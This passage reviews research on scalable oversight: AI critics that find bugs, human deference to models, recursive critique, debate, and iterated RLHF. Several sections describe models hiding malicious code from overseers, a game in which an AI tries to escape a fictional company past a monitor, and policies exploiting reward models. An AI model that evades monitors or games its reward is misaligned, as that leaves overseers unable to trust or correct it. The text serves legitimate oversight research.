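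The gap matters for training because a judge cannot penalise a flaw that nobody points out, even if the helper can detect it. But critiques can also alert people to flaws they don't know about. If no programmer knew about a common security hole, a model trained on programmers' verdicts would learn to rate code with the hole as safe, whereas a critic might describe the hole clearly enough for a programmer to recognise the danger.

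Some evaluations may not get easier when people split them into parts. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging it may require answering hard economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

### Bugs in code

Two years later, OpenAI tested critics on more realistic work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find bugs in Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors supplied most of the known bugs by inserting subtle ones into the code and recording them. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts.

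CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters who did not know who wrote each critique preferred the model's in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that some people could surely outperform the models, but the contractors came from the same pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

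The team also gave reviewers a critique from CriticGPT to edit. These reviewers wrote much more thorough critiques of ChatGPT's own mistakes than reviewers without this help, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's. Their main contribution was to remove some of CriticGPT's invented bugs and trivial complaints, but their critiques still contained more of these than those of unaided reviewers.

A critic that makes more claims will catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing one according to its predicted quality plus a bonus for each problem it raised. They did not know which balance would produce the best training data, because it was too expensive to collect a separate set of judgements and train a model for each setting.

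CriticGPT also found mistakes outside programming. The team ran it on ChatGPT training examples that one person had already rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem in an answer, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged. Even so, it exposed hundreds of errors that a human rater had missed.

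Critics trained without the inserted bugs performed much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because people agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to. The same difficulty could arise at higher levels of recursive reward modelling, where people may be unable to insert a realistic flaw or recognise a good critique of one.

### Help or deference

An assisted person can score well without catching any of the model's mistakes. Suppose someone answers questions with two options each. They know 40% of the answers and guess the rest, so they score 70% on average. A model is right 75% of the time, including on the questions the person cannot answer. If the person trusts the model whenever they are unsure, they score 40% + 60% × 0.75, or 85%. The pair does better than either alone, but on every question where the person needed help, they just repeated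 the model's answer. A reward model trained on the person's answers would learn those mistakes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this partly explains an influential finding by Bowman and colleagues (2022) that people who could question a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people on difficult questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people were most accurate when they did not consult the model and less accurate in longer conversations. This does not prove that people were deferring to the model, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. On questions about long stories, conversation length made no significant difference to accuracy.

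In the main experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, learned that its answers were correct most of the time, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer.

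People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting all of them would have been slightly more accurate than either approach. On questions where GPT-4 was wrong, people's research made them more confident in its answer. Many participants took a lack of contradicting information as a sign that the model was right.

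Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to steer a non-expert towards the correct answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore say that their results are weak evidence about how promising oversight methods are in general. But they knew of no published test with human judges in which such a method had done better than letting people read a leading model's answer and its argument for it.

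People in the OpenAI studies had an easier kind of check to make. A critic could quote a line of code or point to a missing event in a story, and the person could then look for themselves. A layperson who reads about an exception to a rule of evidence may still not be able to tell whether it applies. Help seems most useful when it reduces a judgement to something the person can check, which recursive reward modelling assumes it will do.

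### Criticising the criticism

In the studies above, people judged critiques or suggestions without help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) added further levels of critique in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They proposed that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work, just as criticising the work is easier than producing it.

The researchers began with people alone. Two people answered a question, and a critic read both answers and gave their own. At the second level, someone read the two answers and two critiques before answering. The third level added two second-level critiques. The 32 participants worked on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy rose at every level, but a third-level judgement uses the work of seven people, so the researchers also took majority votes with about the same total effort. These are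 the results for school mathematics:

| What the person did | Accuracy | Majority vote with equal effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| Criticised answers | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Criticised critiques | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Criticised second-level critiques | 93.8% | 93.8% |

Three levels of critique raised accuracy by 27 percentage points over one person's answer, but by only 8 points, or five questions out of 64, over a vote among seven independent answers. The additional levels helped, but much of the 27-point gain came from using more people.

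Wen and colleagues then had Qwen2.5 models write the answers and the lower-level critiques, while people made the final judgement. The questions were harder, and the models did better on them than the participants did. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task and model size | Person alone | Model's answers | Person, level 1 | Person, level 2 | Person, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
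| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People were far more accurate when judging with the model's output than when answering unaided, but deference to the model could explain much of the gain. On the English questions with the larger model, human accuracy rose from 34.4% to 67.2% at level 1, where the model's own answers were already 65.6% accurate. People were generally somewhat more accurate than the material they read, so they were not merely copying it.

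The evidence for further recursion is mixed. In three of the four cases, people did slightly worse at level 3 than at level 2. The drops were no larger than 5 points and may have been due to chance, but they do not support the claim that evaluation keeps getting easier.

When models made every judgement, the extra levels helped little. A test on Qwen2.5-14B partly explains why. The model answered correctly 98.4% of the time when it saw two correct answers, 55.5% when it saw one correct and one incorrect answer, and 1.1% when it saw two incorrect answers. It mostly followed whatever the answers agreed on, so it rarely corrected a shared mistake.

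The method also differs from recursive reward modelling, in which helpers evaluating a novel would assess its plot, characters and prose separately. Here, each level covers the whole question again. And the researchers measured only judging, without training a policy on the results.

### Oversight in several steps

The argument that a whole series of agents could be aligned requires errors not to build up without limit. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how quickly they would. Models took both sides in four games between an overseer and an adversary:

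- In Mafia, a group of villagers has to identify a hidden killer among them.
- In debate, a judge has to choose the correct side after hearing two models argue.
- In the code game, the adversary hides a malicious function in a program, and the overseer has to spot it.
- In the war game, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

The researchers gave each model separate ratings as overseer and adversary, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

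1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they estimated from a public website where people compare chatbots. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no more successful at misleading a judge. In the code game, general ability helped the adversary more than the overseer. More capable adversaries produced working malicious code more often, but that code was no harder to spot.

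Suppose developers want to oversee a model that is 400 points above their trusted model in general ability. The trusted model could oversee it directly, or it could oversee a slightly stronger model, which then oversees the next. Each smaller step is easier, but all of them have to succeed. The table applies the formula to two invented games in which each extra point of general ability adds one point to both ratings.

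| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| Neither side has an advantage at equal ability | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

With two steps in the upper row, the overseer wins each game about 76% of the time, so it wins both about 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). Recursion helps here because the overseer has the advantage in each game. In the lower row, the adversary has the advantage at every step, so extra steps only give the overseer more chances to fail.

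Engels and colleagues calculated that, at a gap of 400 points, the best achievable success rates in their own games were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the war game. The debate figure is only 1.7 percentage points above chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

These are poor odds for a safety method, but they are not estimates for recursive reward modelling. The overseers were models without helpers, so the study did not compare aided with unaided judging. The researchers ran only single steps and calculated the odds for multiple steps by multiplying probabilities, which assumes that failures at different steps are independent. They also prompted models to act as adversaries and did not train a policy on the overseers' verdicts. Finally, catching one malicious program does not make the stronger model trustworthy enough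 to oversee the next model.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A helper may recognize that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated questions such as physics problems. Saunders and colleagues describe the results of human debate experiments as generally mixed.

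For example, suppose a model claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The model divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Nine claims are true and one is false. A helper can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them, so the helper cannot say which claim is false. The helper could show the person the fast test instead, but a long argument about economics or engineering may have no such independent check.

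The same problem can also affect evaluation by critique, as with the helper that has to name a plan's largest weakness. If the person rewards only weaknesses they can confirm, the helper gains nothing by warning that there is a mistake somewhere in a thousand steps, and the flawed plan passes. If the person accepts such warnings without confirming them, the helper can give them about sound plans too. Splitting the evaluation further does not help if the helper cannot tell which part contains the mistake.

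Obfuscated arguments pose a different obstacle from the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured. Better training might teach a model to explain the flaws it can already detect. With an obfuscated argument, the helper may not know where the mistake is, because finding it would take more computation than anyone has.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes that Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed when recursive debate remains reliable despite such arguments. Their method, prover–estimator debate, removes the need to locate the mistake. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

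In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If the claims were independent, the chance that all ten were true would be about 35%, so the estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the false claim. A prover who also does not know where the factor is cannot reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong.

The guarantee requires a stable argument, meaning one in which small errors in the estimated probabilities do not change the conclusion much. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 1,000 true claims and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%. If the claims are treated as independent, the conclusion has a probability of only 37%. An honest prover therefore needs a more stable argument, perhaps one with several separate lines of support. If a stable argument exists, an honest debater can win with about as much computation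 as their opponent uses. This mathematical result about debate does not establish that stable arguments exist for most questions people care about. To use the idea in recursive reward modelling, developers would have to let helpers express doubt as probabilities and find a way to score those probabilities.

### Training on the judgements

Better judgements are useful only if they lead to a better policy. OpenAI trained its book summariser on assisted judgements, but it also split the task, so the results don't isolate the effect of the assisted judgements.

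In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied a different part of the process, repeated training against a learned reward. They tested how far new judgements stop a language model from exploiting its reward model in the way the Atari agents exploited theirs.

The researchers ran four rounds of training. In each, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and chose the better response in each pair. A much smaller reward model learned from these choices, and the policy trained against the small model. They could then compare the small model's scores with those of the large one, which they treated as correct.

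In the first round, the true score collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the two reward models agreed much more closely and the true score no longer collapsed, though a little overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

The researchers got the best results when they trained each new reward model on all the judgements collected so far and restarted the policy from its original state each round. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from bad behaviour it had learned earlier. In versions of recursive reward modelling where the agents are successive versions of one model, a later agent could inherit such behaviour.

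The experiment used no helpers and no recursion in the judging, so it could not compare assisted with unassisted judging. The judge was also correct by definition in every round, so new judgements could correct the small reward model's mistakes. The study therefore could not test what happens when the judge makes mistakes too, as a person would if their helper always missed the same kind of bug.

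OpenAI's two papers on critics do not fill this gap, because neither reports training a policy on assisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critics, but would be expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but cautioned that critics may introduce new biases while removing some human ones, and that training can exploit any consistent bias.

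Their paper is also the most direct statement here from a laboratory about its own use of the method. It describes critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and says the team did not know when a further step would be appropriate or whether critique could support the method effectively. That was OpenAI's position in 2024, and does not show what any laboratory does now. Wolf and colleagues report that companies widely repeat reward modelling with new human judgements, which is the outer loop of recursive reward modelling without the helpers that make it recursive.
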